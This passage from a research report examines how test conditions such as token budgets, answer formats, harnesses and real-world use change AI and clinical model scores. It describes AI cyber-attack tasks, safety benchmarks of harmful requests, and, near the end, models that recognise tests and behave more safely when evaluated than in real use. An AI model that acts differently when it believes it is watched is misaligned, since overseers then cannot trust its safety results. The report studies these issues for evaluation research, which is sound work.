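Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 stopped earliest. They rank last by time allowed and first and second by time worked. The last column favors models that stop early, however, because scores rise fastest at the start and these models are averaged over only the steep part of their curves. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared all seven models between 5% and 20% of the limit, when at least 77% of each model's runs were still going. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still first, but GPT-5.5 was third. Both models make progress quickly, but GPT-5.5's second place is partly a result of stopping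 early.

When the harness restarts agents that quit, 4 of the 21 pairs of models change order on AutoLab, and each involves one of these two. Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points in single runs but trailed it by 3.4 with restarts. The interval for the result with restarts runs from Claude Opus 4.7 being 12.0 points behind to 5.1 ahead, so GPT-5.5 caught up but did not clearly overtake it. The ranking barely changed on FrontierSWE.

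Some testers already correct manually for agents that stop early. In PostTrainBench, a test of AI agents that train other models, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, according to a leaderboard note quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The result better reflects what GPT-5.5 can do in the full time, but is less representative of what a user gets by starting it and leaving it unattended.

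An agent can also stop making progress without ending its run. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) tested one model at five levels of reasoning effort on circuit design. Between two and six hours, the highest level gained 10 percentage points and the next gained 6, while the three lower levels gained nothing. At the lowest level, the runs that still had no solution after six hours had all stopped changing their circuits within the first hour. Those runs would still count as working in S(t), so a low g(t) can also result from a lack of persistence.

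### The AI Security Institute's budget sweeps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a token limit lowers a model's score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) with very large token limits, then read off the score at every point along each run.

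The models could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they were told whether each answer was correct. When a run's text grew too long for the model to take in, a summary replaced the earlier part. The harness ended a run if the model kept submitting equivalent answers. The gains below are averages over the six models, combining runs with and without this feedback.

| Benchmark | Typical published limit (tokens) | Limit tested (tokens) | Gain in points |
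|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Where the typical limit is a range, the gain is measured from the upper end. This explains an apparent conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest task time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. The table therefore understates the gain that the usual limits cut off on most of those tasks.

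The figures for FrontierMath come from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. On the exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. Few users with a hard scientific question have a way to confirm that an answer is correct.

The scoring is also generous because it counts a run as solved from its first correct submission onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the curves can never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse.

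AISI also has results for 71 computer security tasks in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Success rates for all ten models kept rising up to the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8% of the tasks it examined, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A longer exercise simulates an attack on a company's network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

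Newer models gain more from large token limits mainly because they can solve harder tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need for the same task, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A small limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers the scores of models that could have solved them but has little effect on weaker models.

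McFadyen and colleagues divided the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. Efficiency did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or the exam, where the larger limits helped most.

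The failed runs fit this explanation. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, most of them ended because the model kept repeating an answer rather than because it ran out of tokens, and more tokens don't help a model that has no new answer to try.

The token limit also affects how fast AI appears to improve. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the security tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the time horizon is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the upward trend is about 60% steeper at the larger limit.

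Depending on the size of the budget and the model, spending the tokens on several shorter runs is sometimes better than spending them on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a success if any of the ten was right. On the exam, the ten runs did better once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, they did better only once it reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 one long run was still better at the maximum budget.

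### Levels and rankings

AISI's sweeps mostly show changes in the models' scores rather than their ranking. Larger budgets raise scores and widen the lead of newer models, and McFadyen and colleagues report no case of one model overtaking another. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks.

*OWE-Bench* gives the best evidence of a reversal among recent models. Cole and colleagues ran its tasks under time limits that doubled from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time. For an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is under four minutes. The GPT models scored highest when time was short. At the full limit, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 44.2%, a lead of 10.4 points (interval 3.7 to 17.1). The score curves therefore cross, which a reversal requires when the stopping time does not depend on the model. Each limit had its own runs,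 so the reversal does not depend on the assumption behind replays.

*AREX-2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in recorded runs on 188 programming problems. AREX-2, the agent it introduces, did not start with the highest score but took the lead as the budget grew. It scored 65.9 after two hours and 70.7 after five, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7.

More time can also make differences disappear, as it mostly did between two harnesses on Terminal-Bench. In the circuit-design tests, five harnesses using the same model scored between 56% and 72% with two hours and between 80% and 86% with six.

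The time budget can also change which kind of task a single agent does better. *AutoDataBench* (2026) had the model kimi-k3 write new tasks based on three existing benchmarks. With 45 minutes, it scored 0.31 for the office automation benchmark and 0.18 for the scientific computing benchmark. With 180 minutes, it scored 0.56 and 0.62. A developer deciding where the agent needs more training could reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of scores.

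### When people overtook agents

The best-known case of a ranking that reversed with the time budget is RE-Bench, published in 2024, which gave agents and people the same research engineering problems in machine learning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports, citing the Stanford AI Index, that the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours.

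Starace and colleagues found the same pattern on PaperBench in 2025. On four of the papers, o1 led at first but made most of its progress in the first hour. People with doctoral training in machine learning started slowly, perhaps because they were reading, but led after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the people scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

The comparison favoured the people because three of them attempted each paper, only the one with the best result after a week continued, and they could use AI assistants. But o1's plateau does not depend on these advantages. Across all 20 papers, tripling its time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score by only 1.6 points.

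*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) looked for the crossing in newer models and measured the budget in dollars. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by a language model to conclude that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500.

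METR then let six models work on a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 per run. It rechecked every apparent improvement because the measurements are noisy, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimates that Opus 4.8 achieves more than a person for the same money up to $3,300, and GPT-5.5 does up to $2,300. Above those amounts, the person achieves more. METR's rate implies that a person would achieve a 4% gain for $10,000.

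The exact budget at which people overtake Opus 4.8 is uncertain. It is $120 if a 1% gain takes $1,000 of human work, and $14,400 if it takes $10,000. METR also included the cost of computing for experiments in the agents' budgets, where it made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but counted only labour for people. This puts the agents at a disadvantage, but not a decisive one, because people would have passed Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain after spending $3,750 even if the agent had cost nothing.

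The crossing therefore persisted for models available in mid-2026, on one heavily optimised problem. METR's test stopped at GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so it gives little evidence about later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. On OWE-Bench, all six models that Cole and colleagues tested at several limits kept improving up to the full 4 to 18 hours, so the early plateau that let people overtake o1 no longer appears at that scale. But OWE-Bench measures scores against engineering targets, not against people working for the same time. No one has yet measured whether people still overtake the best agents, or after how long. METR expects the crossing to disappear eventually, and notes that if this happened across AI research as a whole, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

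### Which budget to report

AISI argues for testing with large budgets because small ones can understate risk. A model that succeeds at 5% of attacks with 2 million tokens might succeed at 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for extra safeguards. In AISI's security tests, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The higher success rate matters if even one attacker is willing to pay this much, so the average user's budget is the wrong basis for setting the test budget.

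A score is misleading to someone buying an agent for everyday work if it was measured at a budget they would never pay for. There may also be no budget beyond which an agent stops improving. METR quotes Kapoor and colleagues, who point out that the score of AlphaCode, an early programming system, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and to over 30% with a million. A common compromise is to report the score at the budget where the curve levels off, but METR observes that some curves never level off.

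There is also a technical reason for a small limit, since a test cannot distinguish between models that all solve nearly everything. According to an AISI post quoted in METR's note, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons without the limit of 2.5 million tokens. A low limit can thus be useful for comparing models even when the resulting scores are a poor measure of what any of them can do.

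Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the security tests, proposes choosing the limit by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if runs costing $2 each succeed 5% of the time, runs costing $8 succeed 30% of the time, and runs costing $30 succeed 33% of the time, the cost per success is $40, about $27 and about $91, respectively. A very low limit wastes money on runs that end too soon, and a very high one wastes it on runs that would fail anyway. The $8 limit has the lowest cost per success, but it would miss the 3% of runs that need more than $8 to succeed, and these may matter most to someone estimating risk.

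METR's note also describes a score net of cost, in which each agent gets the budget that suits it best. If a point of score is worth v dollars to the user, the agent's value is

the largest value of v × s(x) − x over all budgets x,

where s(x) is its score after spending x dollars. Take policies A and B from the earlier example, and suppose that one hour costs $5 and ten hours cost $50. A scores 50 and 55, and B scores 30 and 80. If a point is worth $1, A is worth $45 at its best budget and B is worth $30. If a point is worth $3, A is worth $145 and B $190. B is the better choice once a point is worth more than $1.50. The dispute over the right budget then becomes a question about what the result is worth, which a user can often answer more easily.

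Which of two models looks better can also depend on the unit of the budget. Cole and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when both use the same number of tokens. At the full time limit, however, Astra scored 10 points lower than Fable 5.2 and cost an average of $235 per attempt, against $105.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, because the upper end shows what well-funded attackers could do and the lower end shows what almost anyone could afford to do. This is the best way to report results, since each reader can pick the point that applies to them. It takes little extra work when one long run supplies every point, as long as testers also make a few separate runs under short limits to check that telling the agent its limit does not change the result. But of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined for benchmark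 scores, 42 gave no token limit and 47 gave no time limit, so readers often cannot tell which point on the curve a score represents.

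## Field studies of systems tested one way and used another

Conditions other than the time or token budget can also change between a test and everyday use. Patients describe their symptoms less completely than the doctors who write test cases, and a hospital may define an illness differently from the company that sells the hospital a model to predict it. Experimenters cannot vary these conditions as easily as a token limit, so much of the evidence comes from field studies, which evaluate a system with the people or at the sites that use it.

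### Medical advice for members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial of medical advice mentioned earlier. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read a scenario as though it were happening to them, then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

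When the models answered alone from the full text, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. For someone deciding whether to offer such a model to the public, the comparison with the control group matters more than the gap between the model and its users.

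Bean and colleagues also checked the transcripts for any mention of a relevant condition, which helps show where the loss occurred.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition, alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Names a relevant condition, in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chooses the right level of care, alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Accuracy fell partly because the models lacked information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out something important, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Accuracy fell further when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7%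 of these were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance.

The scoring may account for part of the 60-point gap. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and a language model asked for all relevant conditions can easily write one. The question about the level of care allowed only one answer, and the gap there was about 12 points. This smaller gap is probably the better guide to how much accuracy was lost when people used the models, although the models were far from reliable on this question even without users.

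The trial gives strong evidence of a level gap and weak evidence of a rank reversal. Of the models tested, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often when alone and most often in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation are about 6 points and overlap. Its users' final answers were no better than those of the other groups. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing the level of care also brought its users no visible benefit, since neither group differed significantly from the control group.

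Bean and colleagues tried two tests without human participants to see whether either would have predicted the result. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did badly on different scenarios than people did. Their choices of the level of care also varied too little, and were either always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

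*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own account and a well-organized case the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close this gap by asking questions. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of them. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

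Google's AMIE is designed to conduct such interviews. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Nobody scored what the patients concluded, so these figures are closest to the middle measurement in the trial, whether the right condition came up in conversation. Patients could discuss the suggestions with their doctors, which may have brought the final diagnoses closer to AMIE's. Even so, the result suggests that incomplete accounts from patients need not reduce accuracy as much as they did with the general-purpose models of 2024.

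The user's training matters too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Medical students can probably tell which findings to report and recognise a good suggestion, whereas many members of the public cannot. The UK trial therefore does not show that people in general gain nothing from a model's help.

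### Dividing the gap between assumptions

The benchmark conditions in Bean and colleagues' trial differed from the conditions of use in several ways at once. Raman and colleagues propose writing the gap as a sum, with one term for each assumption that holds in the test and fails in use:

score in use − score in the test = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_m.

Each Γ is the change in the score when one more assumption no longer holds. In an analysis of the trial data, replacing the doctors' text with single messages from patients lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%. Moving from single messages to whole conversations lowered it to 64%. Accuracy then fell to 34%, which the paper attributes to people, rather than the model, making the final decision.

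| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients write the message | 95% | 83% | 12 |
| The exchange has several turns | 83% | 64% | 19 |
| People make the final choice | 64% | 34% | 30 |

The first two changes concern the text that passes between patient and model, so a better benchmark could include them. Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind them task assumptions. The third change depends on what people do with the advice, so measuring it takes a study with real users. They call the assumption behind it an outcome assumption, and conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap. But the 30 points are what was left over, so they also include any effect of list length on the scoring. A benchmark that allowed the model only one or two conditions would remove that effect without a user study.

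The loss of 19 points between single messages and conversations is surprising, because later messages should add information. There are some possible reasons in the transcripts. In 2 of the 30, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the replies. One figure from three 2024 models is weak evidence about long conversations in general. Raman and colleagues cite a related result from Hager and colleagues (2024), in which models that did well on licensing exams lost up to 15% of their accuracy on cases from real hospital records, where information can be incomplete and change over time.

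The size of each term depends on the order in which the assumptions are dropped. Raman and colleagues do not report a score for the case in which doctors write the messages but deliver the facts over several turns. Suppose that it is 90%. Changing the number of turns first would then give a loss of 5 points for several turns (from 95% to 90%) and 26 for patients' wording (from 90% to 64%). The total is still 31, but the wording now seems to be the main problem, whereas with the table's order it seems to be the turns. The two changes would interact, because several turns would do little harm if each message contained the right facts and much more if the patient had to choose what to mention.

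Averaging over all orders gives each assumption a single number, in this example 19 points for the wording and 12 for the turns. With four assumptions, this requires scores for 16 combinations. Raman and colleagues instead suggest treating an assumption as important only if its term is large in several orders, although they calculate just one order.

A developer planning a particular repair can choose the order of the terms by asking what the repair would change. If an app gave patients a form that drew out everything a doctor would have written, but left the conversation as it was, accuracy before the patient's final choice would rise from 64% to 90%. That 26-point gain is the term for wording when wording comes last, and it is more than twice the 12 points in the table.

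### The same medical cases in four formats

A study of newer models contains nearly all the scores needed to compare both orders. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The original researchers had made ChatGPT Health choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), answer only from the message, and ask no questions.

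Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer but kept the medical facts the same. A doctor checked the rewritten messages, and two language models converted free-text answers into letters.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured case | Letter | 81.8% |
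| Original structured case | Free text | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Letter | 84.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 78.7% |

The score falls by 3.1 points from the first row to the last, which has the most natural format. Changing to patients' wording first raises the score by 2.6 points, and switching to free text then lowers it by 5.7. Switching to free text first lowers the score by 1.2 points, and patients' wording then lowers it by another 1.9. The effect of patients' wording therefore depends on the answer format. The second row is based on half as many runs as the others, and its instructions differ in a few other details, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

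The answer format had its largest effect on the four unambiguous emergencies. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompt and in 50% of free-text answers to the rewritten one. But all of those free-text answers advised the patient to see someone the same day, which the judges scored as C (within 24 to 48 hours) because D requires the emergency department. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to escalate depended on something the patient had to check or report. A real conversation would continue from there, but a single-message test cannot score what follows. Such a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is in use, while the complete written cases in the UK trial made models look much better than they were in use.

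In an earlier experiment with 17 other scenarios, five models scored 6.4 points higher when they answered natural messages in free text than when they answered in the exam format. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 answers when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Both Claude models were right every time in either format. Which format produces higher scores thus depends on the cases as well as the models.

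The ranking also changed with the format. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by 5 points with the original prompt and trailed it by 5 points with natural messages and free text. Each figure comes from two runs of 60 cases, so chance could produce differences of this size.

### A sepsis predictor before and after its revision

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

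The usual measure for such models is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. Researchers in Michigan then checked nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

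Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The model also used antibiotics as an input, but doctors order them when they already suspect an infection, so this input can raise the score without giving staff an earlier warning.

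Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different algorithm that could be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using live scores from 227,091 hospital visits. Epic had told them in a video call that its own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. They found 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the model performed about as well in use as in Epic's tests.

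The table shows how well the model performed in each of the four health systems. The share of flagged patients who had sepsis depends on the alert threshold. At the threshold used here, the model flags 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC | Share of visits with sepsis | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 30.1% |
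| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 20.0% |

The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for them, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. In Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

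A good AUROC also does not guarantee that most alerts are correct. If a share p of patients have sepsis and the model wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis is

0.6p / (0.6p + f(1 − p)).

MetroHealth wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis, against 12% in Oregon, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis was much rarer there. If Oregon had had MetroHealth's error rate, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis. The right alert threshold also varied, from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise many more false alarms.

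The unit of scoring also changes the result. The AUROCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues scored every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the range fell to 0.75–0.86. With a 12-hour window, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

The evidence that the second version outperforms the first is stronger than the evidence for its exact AUROC. The first version ran in the background during the study and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. Wong and colleagues also checked whether the second version's scores merely reflected what doctors already suspected. Its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only the scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests.

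Local tuning may explain why the second version held up, since it brings the training conditions closer to the conditions of use. But all four health systems tuned the model, so there is no untuned version for comparison. Epic had also changed the algorithm and addressed the earlier problems with the definition of sepsis.

### Safety tests and ordinary conversations

Developers often test a model's safety by giving it collections of harmful requests and counting how often it complies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measured how much such requests resemble what people ask chatbots. It compared two well-known collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of conversations.

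One measure compares the words in two prompts, giving more weight to rare words. The average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and about 0.06 between a benchmark prompt and a real query. A second measure, which uses a neural network to compare meaning, gave 0.19 and about 0.06. People ask chatbots about almost everything, so two real queries may also have little in common, and the low figures may partly reflect that variety.

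If a model responds safely to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.57% of prompts drawn in the same way. This sets no limit on its failure rate for other prompts unless there is some reason to think the model treats both kinds alike. For example, a model might be safe on every direct request but unsafe when the same request is part of a role-play. Safe responses in testing are also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

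Kaur points out that real traffic includes deliberate attacks as well as ordinary chat. A safety benchmark may be very different from ordinary queries because its designers wanted it to resemble those attacks. Kaur is not aware of any large public collection of real attacks, so it is unknown whether the benchmark resembles them.

A benchmark can be useful even if it resembles almost none of the requests a model receives in use. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, and that the model responds harmfully to 5% of attacks and 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests. Attacks then cause about five-sixths of the harmful responses, so a benchmark made up entirely of realistic attacks would be a good test of the main danger. But its 5% failure rate would be a poor estimate of the rate across all requests, which is about 6 in 100,000.

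### Agents that lose part of their harness

A company may train an agent in one harness, and its customers may run it in another. Earlier comparisons showed that changing the harness changes models' scores, but gave only weak evidence that it changes how models rank. In *Harness Annealing*, Yang, Chai and Wen (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, training models under different harnesses and testing each version under all of those harnesses.

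The task was to answer questions about large collections of code. The weakest harness gave the model only tools for searching and reading files. The next added a record of progress and a warning against repetition, the third also prescribed the order of work, and the strongest also checked draft answers and sent weak ones back. The training examples were transcripts of GPT-5.5 doing the task under each harness.

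A model that learns from such transcripts may come to depend on the harness. If the checker rejects a draft and GPT-5.5 then reads more files, a model trained on the transcript learns to read more files after a rejection, but not necessarily to notice for itself that it has too little evidence. Yang and colleagues therefore compared "direct" training on whole transcripts with "layered" training, which broke the transcripts into separate decisions and made the model write out the judgments that the harness would otherwise supply.

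These are the scores, out of 100, for a model with 35 billion parameters on the 260 questions of SWE-QA-Pro:

| Version | Tools only | Progress record added | Order of work added | Draft checks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.2 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 73.5 |
| Direct, strongest harness | 30.8 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Direct, tools only | 31.6 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 60.7 |
| Layered, strongest harness | 81.8 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

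After direct training under the strongest harness, the model scored 0.7 points higher than the original in that harness but 41 points lower with tools alone. A developer who tested only in the training harness would have missed the drop. The 0.7-point lead is too small to count on. The model also led by more than 2 points in both middle harnesses, but it trailed the original in all four harnesses on a second set of 720 questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training hurt performance with tools alone than that it improved performance in the other harnesses.

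The third row of scores suggests that the missing harness was not the only cause of the collapse. The version in that row was trained on transcripts made with tools alone, and it did just as badly when tested with tools alone. Direct training seems to have damaged something that the stronger harnesses could partly make up for. Layered training under the strongest harness did not have this effect, and its advantage over the original model was largest when the harness was strongest. The two methods also differed in the amount of text and the number of training updates, so the experiment compares complete training recipes, with a single run of each.

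Yang and colleagues then continued the layered training with transcripts from progressively weaker harnesses. On the larger set of questions, the first such stage raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 72.0 to 77.4 when the model had only tools, but lowered it from 77.5 to 75.1 in the harness that prescribed the order of work. Which version is better therefore depends on the harness customers will use, though the drop is small for a single training run.

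### Several changes at once, ageing models and missing successes

The experiments with formats and harnesses change one thing at a time, or test every combination, so they can trace a difference to its cause. Field studies rarely can. The UK trial changed at once who described the symptoms, how many messages there were and who made the final decision. It still left out the fear and urgency of real illness, because the participants were healthy people reading a scenario. Such a study measures the total gap better than a controlled experiment does, but it is less useful for finding out what would close the gap.

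A field study can also make a system look more successful than it is if it measures only users' opinions. Raman and colleagues describe a trial by Abaluck and colleagues (2026) in which a language model led health workers to reconsider their diagnoses and the tests they ordered. The workers viewed the notes written with its help more favourably, but they became no better at ordering tests for the patients who needed them.

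Using records that companies or regulators already collect is cheaper than running a new study, but the records often lack the information needed for a comparison. For example, US regulators require reports of crashes involving automated cars, but Lin and colleagues point out that some reports are duplicates or unverified, and that the counts are not adjusted for how far each company's cars have driven. One analysis compared the crash rate per mile of Waymo's cars, over 7.14 million miles, with that of human drivers. A reliable comparison of the most serious crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles. Because Waymo runs the cars, it could supply the mileage, but it also has an interest in the result.

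Field studies take time, and language models change quickly. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. The later comparison of formats used newer models but no human participants, so it does not answer that question. Hospital software changes more slowly. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, seven years after its release, so the old validation studies were still relevant to them.

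*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies of five Epic prediction models, including the sepsis model, and found lower and more variable AUROCs than Epic had reported. In a statement reported by Vaidya, Epic replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models, and cited the successful validation of its new sepsis model. The reply is fair for the sepsis model, but when the meta-analysis appeared, its authors had access to only one outside study of any of the models' second versions.

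Published cases probably overstate how often test results fail in use, because a model that falls short of its developer's claims makes news and hospitals have less reason to write a paper confirming those claims. Some confirmations are still published. For example, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 emergency visits at a different group of hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. But the second Epic model may have attracted an independent study of four health systems partly because the first had performed so badly.

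Clinical researchers register trials before the results are known, so there is a record even of trials that are never published. Raman and colleagues propose a similar database for language models, which would list each trial and the assumptions it tested. Registering studies in advance would also show how often test results hold up in use, which the current collection of striking failures cannot show.

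## Experiments on models that can recognise a test

When a hospital model is used on new patients or an agent loses a tool, its score changes because it is less suited to the new conditions. A language model's score can also change because something in the input indicates that a grader will judge the result. The model can then behave differently in testing and in use, even on the same task.

A robot that can observe its remaining time also acts differently when the time limit changes, but a tester can reproduce the limit. If a model can recognise a test, the tester can only remove the signs of testing, because no test can reproduce the condition of not being tested.

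Suppose a model treats a share q of its runs as tests, and that its average score is a in those runs and b in the rest. Then J is qa + (1 − q)b. If the tasks are otherwise the same, the level gap is

J(policy, test) − J(policy, use) = (q_test − q_use) × (a − b).

For example, a model might behave safely in 99% of the runs it treats as tests and in 90% of the others. If it recognises every test and never mistakes real use for one, its rate of safe behaviour is 9 percentage points higher in tests than in real use. More test cases would not reveal this gap, and more realistic inputs would reveal it only if they made the tests harder to recognise.

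### Changing what a model believes about its grader

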